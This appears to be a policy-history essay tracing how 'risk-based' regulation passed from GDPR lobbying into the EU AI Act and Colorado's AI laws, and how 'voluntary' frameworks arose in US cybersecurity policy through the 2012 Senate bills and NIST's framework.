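Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights organization, used freedom-of-information law to obtain the lobbying documents that the Dutch government had received about the GDPR. *De lobby-tomie* (Kreiken, 2016), the organization's report on the documents, called the regulation the most heavily lobbied European law up to that time. The collection covers only one of the governments in the Council, but it contains the lobbyists' requests in their own words.

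Many industries wanted a risk-based approach. Bits of Freedom's *The lobby-tomy 7* mentions banks, the hospitality industry and TechAmerica Europe, which represented technology companies with American parents. Thuiswinkel.org, a Dutch association of online shops, complained to the justice ministry that the proposals lacked one. Even the Dutch royal academy of sciences seemed to favor it. Companies objected most to impact assessments, data protection officers and breach notification, and wanted these duties to apply only where the risks were large. Digital Europe, another technology lobby, wanted companies to decide for themselves what was risky, which Bits of Freedom thought would make it very easy to evade supervision.

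Bits of Freedom cautiously describes the Centre for Information Policy Leadership (CIPL), a policy group at the law firm Hunton & Williams, as one of the most important offices behind the risk-based approach. It writes that the subject came up repeatedly after CIPL launched a framework for it in January 2014. In a white paper that June, *A Risk-based Approach to Privacy*, CIPL proposed that organizations assess how likely their data processing was to cause harm and how serious that harm could be.

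The Council's phrase can't have come from the framework. The ministers had called for a strengthened risk-based approach thirteen months before the framework's launch, and Ireland had rewritten Article 22(1) a year before it. Bits of Freedom itself acknowledges that the term is older. CIPL's letter to the Dutch justice ministry quoted the Council as a supporter of the approach to persuade the ministers to go further, so that letter at least can't have given them the idea.

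CIPL's framework may have contributed to the later wording. The October 2014 text, which appeared after the framework, was the first of these versions to put "likelihood and severity" into Article 22(1). However, Cyprus had already divided risk into harm and probability in December 2012, and British financial supervisors were multiplying impact by probability years before that. The pair is so common in risk assessment that identifying a source would require a longer passage of shared wording.

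CIPL could also have influenced the debate before 2014. It had been the secretariat of the Galway Project, a group of regulators, companies and academics that published a paper on accountability in 2009, and by 2012 some governments were connecting accountability with risk. Companies had more than ten months to complain to governments about costs between the Commission's proposal and the ministers' instruction, and it would be surprising if none did. But Bits of Freedom quotes no letter from 2012 with wording that later appeared in Article 22, and it gives no dates for most of the letters in its discussion of the risk-based approach.

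On September 26, 2014, IAB Europe (2014), which represents online advertisers, wrote to the national experts about the Council's latest draft. It noted that the draft already referred several times to a graduated approach based on actual risk, and made further requests about data on user preferences. By then, lobbyists could present their requests as consistent applications of a principle that governments had accepted.

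Jockum Hildén's *The Politics of Datafication* (2019), a doctoral thesis at the University of Helsinki, compares interest groups' positions with successive drafts of the GDPR. This comparison is more informative than a few striking letters because it includes requests that failed. It can show whose preferences a draft came to match, but a match is weak evidence of influence here because companies and most governments both wanted lower compliance costs.

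The companies had reason to be pleased with the Council's drafts. The law firm Hunton wrote in 2014 that a risk-based approach gave controllers "greater discretion and flexibility" in deciding how to comply.

### Does risk limit people's rights?

The EU's national data protection authorities replied on May 30, 2014, through their joint body, the Article 29 Working Party. Their *Statement on the role of a risk-based approach in data protection legal frameworks* (WP218) accepted that risk could determine how much a controller had to do to comply, for example on impact assessments, security and documentation. But it said that people's rights to see, correct or erase their data applied regardless of risk, as did basic principles such as collecting no more data than necessary. The authorities objected that some people were presenting the approach as an alternative to these rights and principles.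 They also said the approach was not new, because the 1995 directive already tied security measures to risk.

They had grounds for concern about the Council's draft. In the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2013), a cover note to the May 2013 text, Ireland said it had added elements of the approach to the chapter on individuals' rights. Controllers could consider the circumstances and context of their processing when deciding how to inform people about it. Ireland said this would make the rights more effective. *Risk-based approach to data protection* (2014), published that September by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, called the approach "risky for fundamental rights."

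The final GDPR largely follows the authorities' distinction. The tennis club's members and the dating app's users can all ask for a copy of their data, and neither controller can use low risk as a reason to refuse. But the distinction is harder to maintain for data breaches. Under Article 34, a controller generally has to tell the people affected only if the breach is likely to result in a high risk to them. Lawyers can classify this as the controller's duty rather than the individual's right, but a person affected by a lesser breach may still never hear about it.

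Scholars disagree about how deeply the two approaches conflict. Raphaël Gellert, in *We Have Always Managed Risks in Data Protection Law* (2016), argued that they have more in common than the debate suggests, because protecting a right also involves weighing interests and choosing safeguards. Claudia Quelle, in *Enhancing Compliance under the General Data Protection Regulation* (2018), argued that controllers must adjust how they apply the law's norms to the risks people face. She thought this could protect people better than box-ticking, but saw a danger in relying so heavily on controllers. Gellert is persuasive that privacy law has always involved weighing interests, but that doesn't settle who should do the weighing. A company that weighs its customers' privacy against its own costs has a stake in the outcome.

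The dispute continued when the Commission proposed to relax the GDPR's record-keeping rules. The Dutch government was asked, among other things, whether small companies should have to record only their high-risk processing. It agreed with the EU's data protection bodies that the changes were limited and left the core principles alone. A broader set of amendments, the Digital Omnibus, has met more resistance. Bits of Freedom's *De Digitale Omnibussen zwakken fundamentele Europese rechten af* (2026) argues that the Commission is using simplification as a pretext for weakening data protection, and that the proposals would do little to reduce administrative burdens.

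## How did "risk-based" become the organizing idea of the EU AI Act?

In 2018, the European Commission appointed 52 experts from companies, universities and civil society to advise it on AI. This High-Level Expert Group published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* in April 2019. The guidelines set out seven voluntary requirements, including human oversight, transparency and technical robustness. Risk plays a small part in them. The experts recommended precautions in proportion to the size of a risk, but they did not sort AI systems into classes. In June, the group published policy recommendations that proposed several classes of risk, with stronger regulation where harm was more likely or more serious.

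In October 2019, Germany's Data Ethics Commission, a government advisory panel, turned the idea into a detailed scheme, a pyramid with five levels. Systems at the bottom, with little or no potential for harm, would need no special rules. At the second level, companies would have to publish risk assessments; at the third, they would need approval before using a system; and at the fourth, they would have to give regulators a live connection to it. Systems at the top would be fully or partially banned.

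Officials in Brussels had access to this scheme, since a background study for the European Commission's 2021 impact assessment has a section on it, alongside sections on policies in Canada, Singapore and other countries. The AI Act's levels look like a shorter version of the pyramid, with bans at the top and no new duties at the bottom. The German panel is therefore a plausible source for them, though the expert group had proposed classes of risk four months before the panel did.

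### The White Paper's two-part test

By January 2020, the Commission's options for regulating AI included "risk-based" requirements. A paper of January 17 outlined a coming White Paper, a document that sets out policy ideas for consultation. According to *European Strategy on artificial intelligence*, an analysis of the paper by the German think tank cep, the third option was mandatory risk-based requirements for high-risk applications. Cep warned that without a precise definition of "high-risk," companies would have a reason to play down the dangers of their products.

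The European Commission proposed a risk-based approach in the White Paper, which came out in February. It wanted rules that would be effective without putting a disproportionate burden on companies, especially small ones, and it chose this approach "to strike this balance." The GDPR's negotiators had started from a similar worry about costs.

The White Paper would have classed an AI application as high-risk if it met two conditions. It had to be in a sector where significant risks were likely, such as healthcare, transport or energy, and the law would list every such sector. The particular use also had to be risky. Healthcare would probably be listed, for example, but a flaw in a hospital's appointment system would not normally be dangerous enough to justify legislation. The Commission made exceptions for a few uses it considered high-risk in any sector, including recruitment and remote biometric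 identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd.

High-risk applications would have to meet requirements including those on training data, record-keeping, accuracy and human oversight. The Commission credited the expert group's 2019 guidelines for these requirements, but the guidelines are not a documented source for the method of deciding which systems are high-risk.

Responses to the test were mixed. In its *European Commission white paper on artificial intelligence*, the Scottish Government found the test clear and easy to understand, but thought it might be too simple for some complex uses. The think tank cep, in its *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), welcomed the decision to limit mandatory rules to high-risk applications, but found the definition too imprecise because the Commission had not explained when a risk was "significant."

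### What the consultation found

The European Commission took public comments on its *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* from February 19 to June 14, 2020, according to its page of consultation results (European Commission, 2020). In its first summary, the Commission counted 1,215 responses (Science|Business, 2020). About 42.5% of respondents agreed with limiting new compulsory requirements to high-risk applications and 30.6% doubted this was right, according to *Commission* (Wahl, 2020), a legal news report. Among businesses, 54.6% agreed.

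In a separate question, also 42% of respondents wanted a new regulatory framework for AI, while 33% thought that changes to existing laws might be enough and 3% were content with the laws as they stood. Science|Business reported that a slim majority of companies saw a need for new legislation on high-risk uses. But a company that wanted no new law could also agree that any compulsory rules should cover only high-risk uses. The respondents had also chosen to take part, so we can't infer from their answers what Europeans in general thought.

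Businesses mostly used "risk-based" to argue for a narrower law. Google endorsed the approach, but wanted regulators to consider how likely a harm was as well as how severe, and to weigh what would be lost by not using AI. DIGITALEUROPE (2020), the technology lobby that had wanted companies to judge their own risks under the GDPR, called for a "balanced yet effective" framework. It also pointed out that it was a member of the expert group advising the Commission on AI. The phrase may have entered AI policy from privacy law through DIGITALEUROPE, although officials who had worked on the GDPR would have known it anyway.

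Civil society groups were more likely to challenge the risk-based premise. The Open Society European Policy Institute (2021) argued against regulating only "so-called 'high risk' scenarios" and for a broader law to protect human rights and counter discrimination. In February 2021, the digital rights group Access Now argued that the EU should regulate AI on the basis of rights, not risks. The data protection authorities had made a similar point about the GDPR in 2014.

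### From the 2021 proposal to Recital 26

The Commission's proposal for the AI Act, published on April 21, 2021, dropped the earlier test that combined a risky sector with a risky use. Article 6 provided two ways for an AI system to be high-risk. The first covered AI that was a safety component of a product, or was itself the product, if that product already needed a safety check by an outside body, as many medical devices do. The second covered uses listed in Annex III under eight areas, including education, employment, access to essential services and policing.

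Recital 14 of the proposal explained this structure by calling for "a clearly defined risk-based approach", a phrase now in Recital 26. The next sentence said that the type and content of the rules should match the intensity and scope of the risks. Both sentences stayed almost unchanged through three years of negotiation. Article 6 changed much more, as governments and members of the European Parliament argued over whether every use on the list was risky. The table covers the list but not the rules on products. The "provider" is the company that puts the system on the market.

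| Version | Which uses are high-risk | Who can decide that a listed use is not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| White Paper, February 2020 | Risky uses in listed sectors, plus a few uses in any sector | Not specified |
| Commission's proposal, April 2021 | Every use in Annex III | Nobody |
| Council's position, December 2022 | Uses in Annex III, unless the system's output is "purely accessory" to a decision and so unlikely to create a significant risk | The provider, at first |
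| Parliament's position, June 2023 | Uses in Annex III that pose a significant risk of harm | The provider, after notifying a regulator, which has three months to object |
| Adopted Act, 2024 | Uses in Annex III, unless the system meets one of four conditions and poses no significant risk | The provider, which must document its reasons and register the system |

Article 6(3) lists the four conditions. A provider can claim an exemption if its system performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of work a person has already finished, detects departures from earlier decision patterns without replacing human review, or does preparatory work for an assessment. A system that profiles people, meaning it uses their data to evaluate things like their performance or reliability, is always high-risk.

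An employer might use two tools to help with job applications, which is on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The first tool puts every CV into the same layout. Its provider could call this a narrow procedural task, write down why, and avoid the requirements for high-risk systems. The second scores applicants on their likely performance. It profiles them, so its provider cannot claim this exemption. Under the 2021 proposal, the first tool might have been high-risk too, depending on how broadly a regulator read the list.

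The exemptions added self-assessment to the Commission's proposed risk categories, because the provider makes the first judgment about its own product. Regulators can reverse that judgment and fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules, but they first have to notice the system. For this reason, more than a hundred civil society organizations urged the negotiators in September 2023 to return to the Commission's version. Supporters of the exemptions also had a fair point. The White Paper had recognized in 2020 that not every use of AI in a risky sector is dangerous, and a law that treated the CV formatter like the scoring tool would have fitted poorly with its own Recital 26.

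### Product safety, privacy law and the British model

Product-safety law is by far the most likely source of the Act's structure. The Commission's memorandum on the 2021 proposal refers to the New Legislative Framework, the EU's common system for product rules. Under this system, a manufacturer checks a product against essential requirements, sometimes with an outside body, and then puts a CE mark on it. The AI Act uses the same procedure and much of the same vocabulary, including "conformity assessment" and "notified body." Article 6(1) also makes the high-risk label depend on a list of existing product laws.

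The drafters also copied existing wording. The adopted Act defines risk as the combination of "the probability of an occurrence of harm and the severity of that harm." The EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices contains almost exactly the same definition, as does an international guide for writers of safety standards. The shared wording is too long to be a coincidence, but it doesn't show which text the drafters used. The definition was not in the 2021 proposal and was added during the negotiations.

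In a footnote to its White Paper, the Commission warned that other EU laws, such as those on product safety, might categorize risks differently. It also noted that general safety law covered products but not services, and that the position of stand-alone software was unclear. The Annex III list fills this gap by applying product-style duties to systems whose main danger is unfairness to a job applicant or benefits claimant, a kind of harm that engineering safety tests were not designed to detect.

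The GDPR contributed to that part of the law. In March 2020, the law blog Technology's Legal Edge (2020) described the White Paper's approach as "similar to that of GDPR." The White Paper's examples of risky uses included those with "legal or similarly significant effects" for a person's rights, which closely follows the GDPR's article on automated decisions. Parliament later added a duty for some users of high-risk systems to assess the effects on fundamental rights. Under Article 27, these users can reuse parts of the impact assessment that the GDPR requires. But under the GDPR, a controller usually makes the first assessment of risk, while EU legislators wrote the AI Act's list.

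There is still little evidence for the British origin that Kaminski proposed. The White Paper's discussion of scope does not mention Hampton, the FSA or inspection planning.

### How "systemic risk" changed its meaning

For general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, the AI Act uses a second risk term, "systemic risk", which began in finance. There it means the danger that one failure spreads through the whole system. After the 2007–09 financial crisis, the EU set up the European Systemic Risk Board. Its 2010 founding regulation defines systemic risk as a risk of disruption in the financial system that could seriously harm the internal market and the real economy. From 2011, the Basel Committee developed extra capital requirements for the largest and most interconnected banks.

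The Digital Services Act of 2022 (DSA) took the term "systemic risk" outside finance. It requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the systemic risks of their services every year and to reduce them. The listed risks include the spread of illegal content and harmful effects on elections, public health and children. The DSA does not define the term or attribute it to banking law. Like bank supervision, it has a size threshold, heavier duties above it and a central supervisor for the largest firms, so borrowing from finance is likely but unproven.

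Negotiators added a class of AI models "with systemic risk" to the AI Act in late 2023, a year after the release of ChatGPT. Neither the Council's 2022 position nor Parliament's 2023 position had included it. The adopted Act refers to the rules on systemic risk in the Digital Services Act (DSA). If a model is built into a very large platform that has complied with those rules, the AI Act presumes that the model meets the corresponding AI duties, unless significant new risks emerge. The European Union tied the two laws more closely together in 2026 by making the risk assessment and audit that the DSA already requires the starting point for AI systems embedded in such platforms.

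Under Article 3(65), a systemic risk is specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' reach, or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and it must be able to spread at scale through the products built on them. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic sums that a computer performs. A common estimate is:

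training operations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6.3 × 10^24 operations, which is below the threshold. Training one with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^25, so the provider has to notify the Commission. The provider can argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. Providers of models classified as posing systemic risk must test them, reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A code of practice describes one way to meet these obligations.

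By this point, the meaning of "systemic risk" had changed considerably. A large bank is a systemic risk mainly because of what would happen to others if it failed. A general-purpose model could be one even when it works exactly as its user wants, for example by helping with a biological weapon. Contagion was central to the banking idea, but the AI Act comes close to it only where it refers to harm spreading through other products. Banking supervisors measure systemic risk by a bank's size and connections, while the Act uses the computing power that went into training. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, describes the result as two systems of regulation, one for AI systems based on their risks and another for general-purpose models based on their capabilities.

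Computing power is a rough stand-in for danger, much as size was for the FSA. One advantage is that a company can estimate it before training ends. However, a better training method could produce a dangerous model below the threshold, and a large model could be harmless.

### Is the Act truly risk-based?

Martin Ebers, a law professor at the University of Tartu, thinks much of the Act is not truly risk-based. In *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he argues that genuine risk regulation would weigh a technology's benefits against its dangers, rest on evidence about actual harm and allow for differences between individual cases. He objects that the Act mostly considers dangers and that its list of high-risk uses owes more to political compromise than to data. Its categories are also largely fixed in advance, so a system can face heavy duties because of the area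 in which people use it, even if it is unlikely to hurt anyone. Ebers would keep the law but have officials use guidelines, technical standards and the Commission's power to amend the list to bring the Act closer to its stated principle.

The Act partly addresses some of this criticism. Article 7 requires the Commission to weigh a use's likely benefits as well as its harms when it considers changing Annex III, and the Article 6(3) exemptions allow for individual cases, though they are narrow. More fundamentally, Ebers asks for evidence that often doesn't exist. Where it doesn't, as Fry argued of some AI technologies, legislators can either make a judgment or wait until enough people have been harmed. Fixed categories also help companies, which can read the list before they build a product.

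In *The European Risk-Based Approaches* (2022), Giovanni De Gregorio and Pietro Dunn treat the GDPR, the DSA and the draft AI Act as three versions of one approach. The GDPR works from the bottom up, since each controller assesses its own risks. The AI Act works from the top down, since the legislature has already sorted uses by risk, and the DSA falls in between. On this view, Ebers is measuring the Act against one kind of risk regulation when EU law contains several. That seems right about how the term "risk-based" is used, but it doesn't answer his practical complaint, because the legislature can still sort uses badly.

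*Between Risk Management and Proportionality*, by University of Oslo law professor Tobias Mahler, distinguishes two roles of risk in the 2021 proposal. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risk in the ordinary sense, by identifying possible harms and reducing them. The division into risk levels, meanwhile, gives the legislature a narrative about proportion, in which the heaviest rules fall on the most dangerous uses. This narrative helps justify the law both to people who fear too much regulation and to people who fear too little. It may be accurate, but Mahler's reading gives a reason to check whether each category matches the danger instead of accepting the label as proof.

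Opponents could both use the phrase "risk-based." A trade group could use it to call for fewer rules, while Parliament could defend the same approach and add new bans.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

On November 19, 2025, the Commission sent Parliament and the Council of the European Union a proposal to amend the Act, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, mainly because technical standards for high-risk systems were late and several countries had not yet appointed the authorities that would enforce the law. The Commission estimated that the changes would save €297.2 million to €433.2 million. It did not prepare an impact assessment because, it said, the changes were technical and left no policy options worth comparing. It also said they would not affect which AI systems the Act regulates.

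The negotiators went further and changed the scope by narrowing the definition of a "safety component." A component now has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. AI that serves only convenience, efficiency or similar purposes does not qualify, but any AI whose failure would endanger health and safety still does. For example, software that stops lift doors from closing on someone would meet the definition, while software that only decides which of several lifts to send normally would not.

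The negotiators wrote the justification for this change while they were reaching a deal. A negotiating table from the Council of the European Union, dated May 8, 2026, shows the Commission's proposal, the positions of Parliament and the Council, and the draft agreement in parallel columns, and the recital on safety components appears only in the draft agreement. In that recital, the negotiators described the narrower definition as "in line with the risk-based approach" and objected that the old one risked "a disproportionate scope." In the final text, the European Union replaced the words about scope with a second appeal to the risk-based approach.

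In 2020, the Commission offered a risk-based approach as a way to make regulation proportionate. By 2026, legislators were treating it as an established principle of the Act and a reason to shorten the list of regulated systems, though in theory it could also justify a longer list. The Omnibus's new bans cover AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The recitals on these bans cite a "severe risk" to people's rights, but they rely at least as much on dignity and the harm to victims.

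Other amendments changed the registration rules and the treatment of some products. The Commission had wanted to delete the duty to register systems that providers exempt under Article 6(3). The adopted version keeps the register but asks for less information, and providers must still document their reasoning. The register is one of the few ways outsiders can learn that a company has exempted a system. Machinery moved to a separate regime, under which the Commission must write equivalent AI requirements into the machinery regulation by August 2028. A product also no longer counts as high-risk if it needs an outside check only for an issue such as radio interference.

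The rules for uses in Annex III will now apply from December 2, 2027, instead of August 2026. Those for AI in regulated products will apply from August 2, 2028, a year later than before. The Commission had wanted to link the dates to the availability of standards, but the legislators chose fixed dates. According to the European Parliament's research note, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published one harmonized standard, on quality management.

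Parliament approved the amendments in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), a press release about the vote, described the amendments as supporting companies while maintaining the Act's "main provisions and risk-based approach." Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, agrees that little of substance changed, but considers this a failure. She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the EU has only delayed dealing with the problem. Her description suits the postponed deadlines better than the new definition, which permanently removes some systems from the high-risk class.

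### Colorado's "high-risk" law

In May 2024, the month the Council gave the AI Act its final approval, Colorado's governor signed Senate Bill 24-205, the first broad state law on AI discrimination in the United States. It called an AI system "high-risk" if the system made, or was a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision" about matters such as a person's job, loan, housing or healthcare. Developers and users of these systems would have had to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination, and users would also have needed a risk management program and regular impact assessments.

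The label and many of the listed areas match the EU's Annex III, and Colorado's legislators could have read the European drafts. But they appear to have taken some of the wording from Colorado's own privacy law of 2021. The AI bill defined a consequential decision as one with a "material legal or similarly significant effect" on access to a list of services, and the privacy law had already used "legal or similarly significant effects" with much the same list. That phrase closely resembles the GDPR's article on automated decisions, so European privacy law may have influenced Colorado's AI law through the earlier state statute. Colorado's AI law was also simpler than the EU's, with one regulated category instead of tiers of bans, duties and disclosures.

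Legislators postponed the 2024 law from February to June 2026, then repealed and replaced it on May 14, 2026, before it took effect (LawFuel, *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act*, 2026). PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) describes the new law, Senate Bill 26-189, as a shift of focus from the technology to its outcomes. In *A view from DC* (2026), Zweifel-Keegan considers it narrower than the old law but still significant for the systems it covers. Lawyers call it the Colorado ADMT Act, after "automated decision-making technology."

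The new law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and companies are still contesting the details. In October 2026, technology, banking and other business groups asked Colorado's attorney general to reconsider his proposed rules on chatbots and on AI in consequential decisions. According to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*, the groups said the rules might conflict with existing laws and leave companies too little time to comply.

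## How did "voluntary" pass from internet and cybersecurity policy into AI frameworks?

In the United States, private bodies such as ASTM International write many of the technical standards for products, from steel to toys. Manufacturers, users and officials choose whether to take part, and they decide by consensus, so the legal term for these standards is "voluntary consensus standards." The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995, which President Clinton signed in March 1996, required federal agencies to use them instead of writing their own, unless that would be unlawful or impractical.

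"Voluntary" in this phrase describes how people make a standard, not whether a company may ignore it. Toy manufacturers could choose whether to follow ASTM's toy safety standard until 2008, when Congress made it mandatory.

Clinton's officials also wanted companies to write many of the rules for the internet. The first principle of their 1997 policy paper, *A Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*, was that the private sector should lead. On privacy, they preferred self-regulation and said they would reconsider if it failed. In 2000, the Federal Trade Commission reported that only about a fifth of the commercial websites in a random sample at least partly followed all four of its basic privacy principles. A majority of the commissioners asked Congress for a privacy law, but Congress did not pass a general one.

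George W. Bush's administration took a similar view of computer security. Its 2003 national strategy said that federal regulation would not be the main way to secure cyberspace. But in December 2008 a commission convened by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, advised the incoming president that voluntary action was not enough and that the government should set minimum standards.

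### The Cybersecurity Act of 2012

By 2011 the argument was about critical infrastructure, such as power grids, banks and water systems, much of which belongs to private companies. The White House proposed legislation to protect the most important systems. Beauchesne (2011), an official at the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, called the proposal a "mandatory cybersecurity regime." The Commerce Department suggested a less strict approach for internet businesses outside critical infrastructure. In August 2011 the Chamber praised the department for "the idea of a voluntary cybersecurity framework" for these businesses. The phrase was in use eighteen months before a president ordered such a framework.

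In February 2012, Joe Lieberman, Susan Collins and other senators introduced the Cybersecurity Act. Under a draft from the Senate Commerce Committee, the secretary of homeland security would designate systems whose failure could cause mass deaths, catastrophic economic damage or similar harm. The secretary would set "risk-based" performance requirements for each sector. Owners could choose their own security measures, but every year they would have to certify that the measures were good enough or submit an outside assessment. An owner that broke the rules and didn't fix the problem in time would face civil penalties.

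The sponsors could not get the 60 votes to end debate. In July they introduced a weaker bill, S. 3414. Lieberman later explained the change in the Congressional Record's *Cybersecurity Act of 2012* (2012): "we took a big step, which was to make those mandatory standards voluntary."

Under the new bill (U.S. Senate, 2012), industry groups would propose security practices, and a council of federal agencies would adopt, amend or add to them. Owners could then apply for certification. If hackers attacked a certified owner that was in substantial compliance, the victims could still sue it for their losses but not for punitive damages. Certified owners would also get faster security clearances and better information about threats. An owner that failed to comply and did not promptly correct the problem would lose its certificate.

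Some parts of S. 3414 were still compulsory. Owners of the most critical systems would have to report significant attacks. Section 103(g) also let an agency that already regulated an industry's security adopt the practices "as mandatory requirements." An agency that had not done so within a year would have to explain why to Congress. The bill gave agencies no new powers, so the clause mattered most to industries that already had a security regulator.

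The Chamber opposed this version of the bill too. Its chief lobbyist, Bruce Josten, told senators that the bill would shift companies' resources "toward meeting government mandates," according to Dark Reading's *While federal officials plea for legislation, Chamber of Commerce puts weight behind defeat of cybersecurity bill*. According to Congressional Digest, the Chamber thought the government would still be too involved in creating the standards. In their reply, which appears in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Rockefeller, Cosponsors Correct Chamber of Commerce Confusion on Cybersecurity*, the sponsors said they were "baffled" and pointed out that the Chamber had co-written a 2011 paper recommending incentives for companies to "voluntarily adopt additional security practices."

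Section 103(g) gave the U.S. Chamber of Commerce good reason to doubt the label "voluntary," but the Chamber also wanted more in return for companies' cooperation. In a letter to the Commerce Department the following April, the Chamber (2013) called the bill's protection from lawsuits "relatively weak" and too little to win businesses over.

The Senate voted 52 to 46 to end debate in August and 51 to 47 in November, both short of the 60 votes needed. Republicans had also complained that Democratic leaders left too little time for debate, so the Chamber's opposition may not have been decisive. Still, the sponsors had changed the bill to meet objections from business, and the Chamber's position was a central subject of the debate.

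### An order to write a framework

President Obama had said he would act alone if Congress did not. On February 12, 2013, he signed Executive Order 13636, which directed NIST to lead development of a framework for reducing cyber risks to critical infrastructure. The order also set up a voluntary program to encourage companies to use it.

The Congressional Research Service's *The 2013 Cybersecurity Executive Order* (2014) identifies two differences between the order and the failed legislation. The order directed NIST to coordinate a framework led by the private sector, which none of the major bills had done. It also could not give companies the protection from lawsuits offered in S. 3414, because that required a statute. This left the president with a voluntary program that gave companies fewer rewards for joining.

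He kept a role for regulation. Under the order, agencies that regulated critical infrastructure had to review whether their existing rules were adequate and propose action if they were not, but they gained no new authority.

NIST published the first version of the framework in February 2014. It has three parts. The core is a list of cybersecurity outcomes, grouped under five functions: identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. The profiles describe which outcomes an organization achieves now and which it wants to achieve. The tiers, from "partial" to "adaptive," describe how thoroughly the organization manages cyber risk.

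For example, a water company might find that nobody checks who has logged in to the computers that control its pumps. It would record this in its current profile, put daily checks in its target profile and make a plan to close the gap. It could also choose monthly checks, because NIST does not inspect companies or approve their targets.

| Part of the obligation | Original bill, February 2012 | Revised bill, July 2012 | NIST framework, 2014 |
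|---|---|---|---|
| Who owes it | Owners of designated systems | Owners that seek certification | Nobody |
| What triggers it | The government's designation of a system | The owner's application | Nothing |
| What standard applies | Performance requirements set by the secretary | Practices proposed by industry and adopted by a federal council | The company's own target |
| Who judges | The owner or an outside assessor, then a regulator | The owner or an outside assessor, then the council | The company |
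| What follows a breach | Civil penalties if the owner doesn't fix the problem | Loss of the certificate and its benefits | Nothing under the framework itself |

The table covers the security standards but leaves out the revised bill's duty to report attacks. It also leaves out requirements under other laws. For example, a bank or an electricity company had to obey its own regulator's security rules whether or not it used NIST's framework.

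### What the Chamber told NIST and Congress

NIST asked for public comments two weeks after Obama signed the order. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2013) replied on April 8 that business should lead the work and that mandates were "too static to keep pace with dynamic cyber threats." It wanted outside audits to be "optional, not mandatory." It also put "voluntary" in quotation marks when referring to the new program, which suggests it did not expect the program to stay voluntary.

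Three weeks later, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce explained its reasons more fully in a letter to the Commerce Department. It said companies would work with NIST if they could manage risks "in a context that is nonbinding," and that they cared less about incentives than about avoiding a program that would later become rigid "because of new rules or mandates."

NIST published a preliminary version of the framework in October, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce responded with *Preliminary Cybersecurity Framework Comments* (2013). "The Framework needs to state that using it is voluntary," the Chamber wrote, and companies should not have to carry out every activity on the list. The Chamber also addressed a dispute over what it meant to "adopt" the framework. It defined adoption as voluntarily using the framework as part of a company's risk management. NIST's definition, quoted in the letter, was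 that an organization used the framework as "a key part of its systematic process" for handling cyber risks. Neither definition set a minimum level of security, so a company could adopt the framework, discover a serious weakness and decide not to fix it.

NIST had already taken the position that adoption of the framework should not be mandatory before the U.S. Chamber of Commerce sent its December letter. The letter welcomed that position but was not its source. The evidence that the Chamber influenced the framework is better on privacy. The Chamber objected to a long appendix on protecting personal data, suggested deleting it and pointed to an alternative that NIST already had. In its *Views on the Framework for Improving Critical Infrastructure Cybersecurity* (2016), the Chamber thanked NIST for putting "a more tailored privacy statement" in the final version. The change followed the Chamber's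 request and moved the text in the direction it wanted, although the Chamber was probably not the only critic of the appendix.

Congress then wrote the voluntary approach into law. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter supporting S. 1353, the “Cybersecurity Act of 2013”* (2013) praised the bill's "nonregulatory provisions" and welcomed the fact that it did not codify the details of the framework before companies had tried it. The bill became the Cybersecurity Enhancement Act of 2014, which Obama signed that December. The act directs NIST to support a "voluntary, consensus-based, industry-led" set of standards and to identify security measures that infrastructure owners may voluntarily adopt. It gives no agency regulatory authority, and it bars agencies from regulating a company using information the company gave NIST for this work.

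The U.S. Chamber of Commerce had dropped the quotation marks around "voluntary" in its December 2013 letter. In Senate testimony titled *Building a More Secure Cyber Future*, Beauchesne (2015) called the framework a success and asked for existing regulations to fit its "collaborative and voluntary nature." A year later the Chamber warned that companies would abandon the process if agencies used the framework "as fly paper to affix new mandates." The Chamber, which had first demanded that the framework itself be voluntary, was now using it to argue against mandatory rules elsewhere.

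The same letter shows that some agencies saw the voluntary approach as conditional. It quotes the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which oversees the security of water systems. In 2014 the EPA supported a voluntary partnership but warned that it could reconsider regulation if too few companies implemented the framework.

### The case that voluntary was too weak

Supporters of regulation argued that voluntary efforts had not protected critical infrastructure well enough and that mandatory rules had worked in electricity and finance, according to the Congressional Research Service. Opponents thought more rules would be expensive and ineffective and might slow innovation.

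One argument for compulsion is that a company suffers only part of the harm from its own bad security. If hackers shut down a power company, it loses revenue, but its customers may lose heating, refrigeration and medical equipment. The company may therefore spend less on security than its customers would want, even if its managers understand the risk. Lieberman made a similar point in the Congressional Record when he compared a cyberattack on the grid to Hurricane Sandy, which had left some people without power for weeks. He also denied that the original bill had dictated methods to business, saying its standards were general principles that left companies to find the best way of meeting them.

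Events later strengthened this side of the argument. In 2014 the Transportation Security Administration, which oversees pipeline security, had told the White House it preferred voluntary approaches. In May 2021, criminals attacked the computers of Colonial Pipeline, and the company shut down a major fuel pipeline to the East Coast for several days. The agency then ordered pipeline companies to report attacks and take specific precautions.

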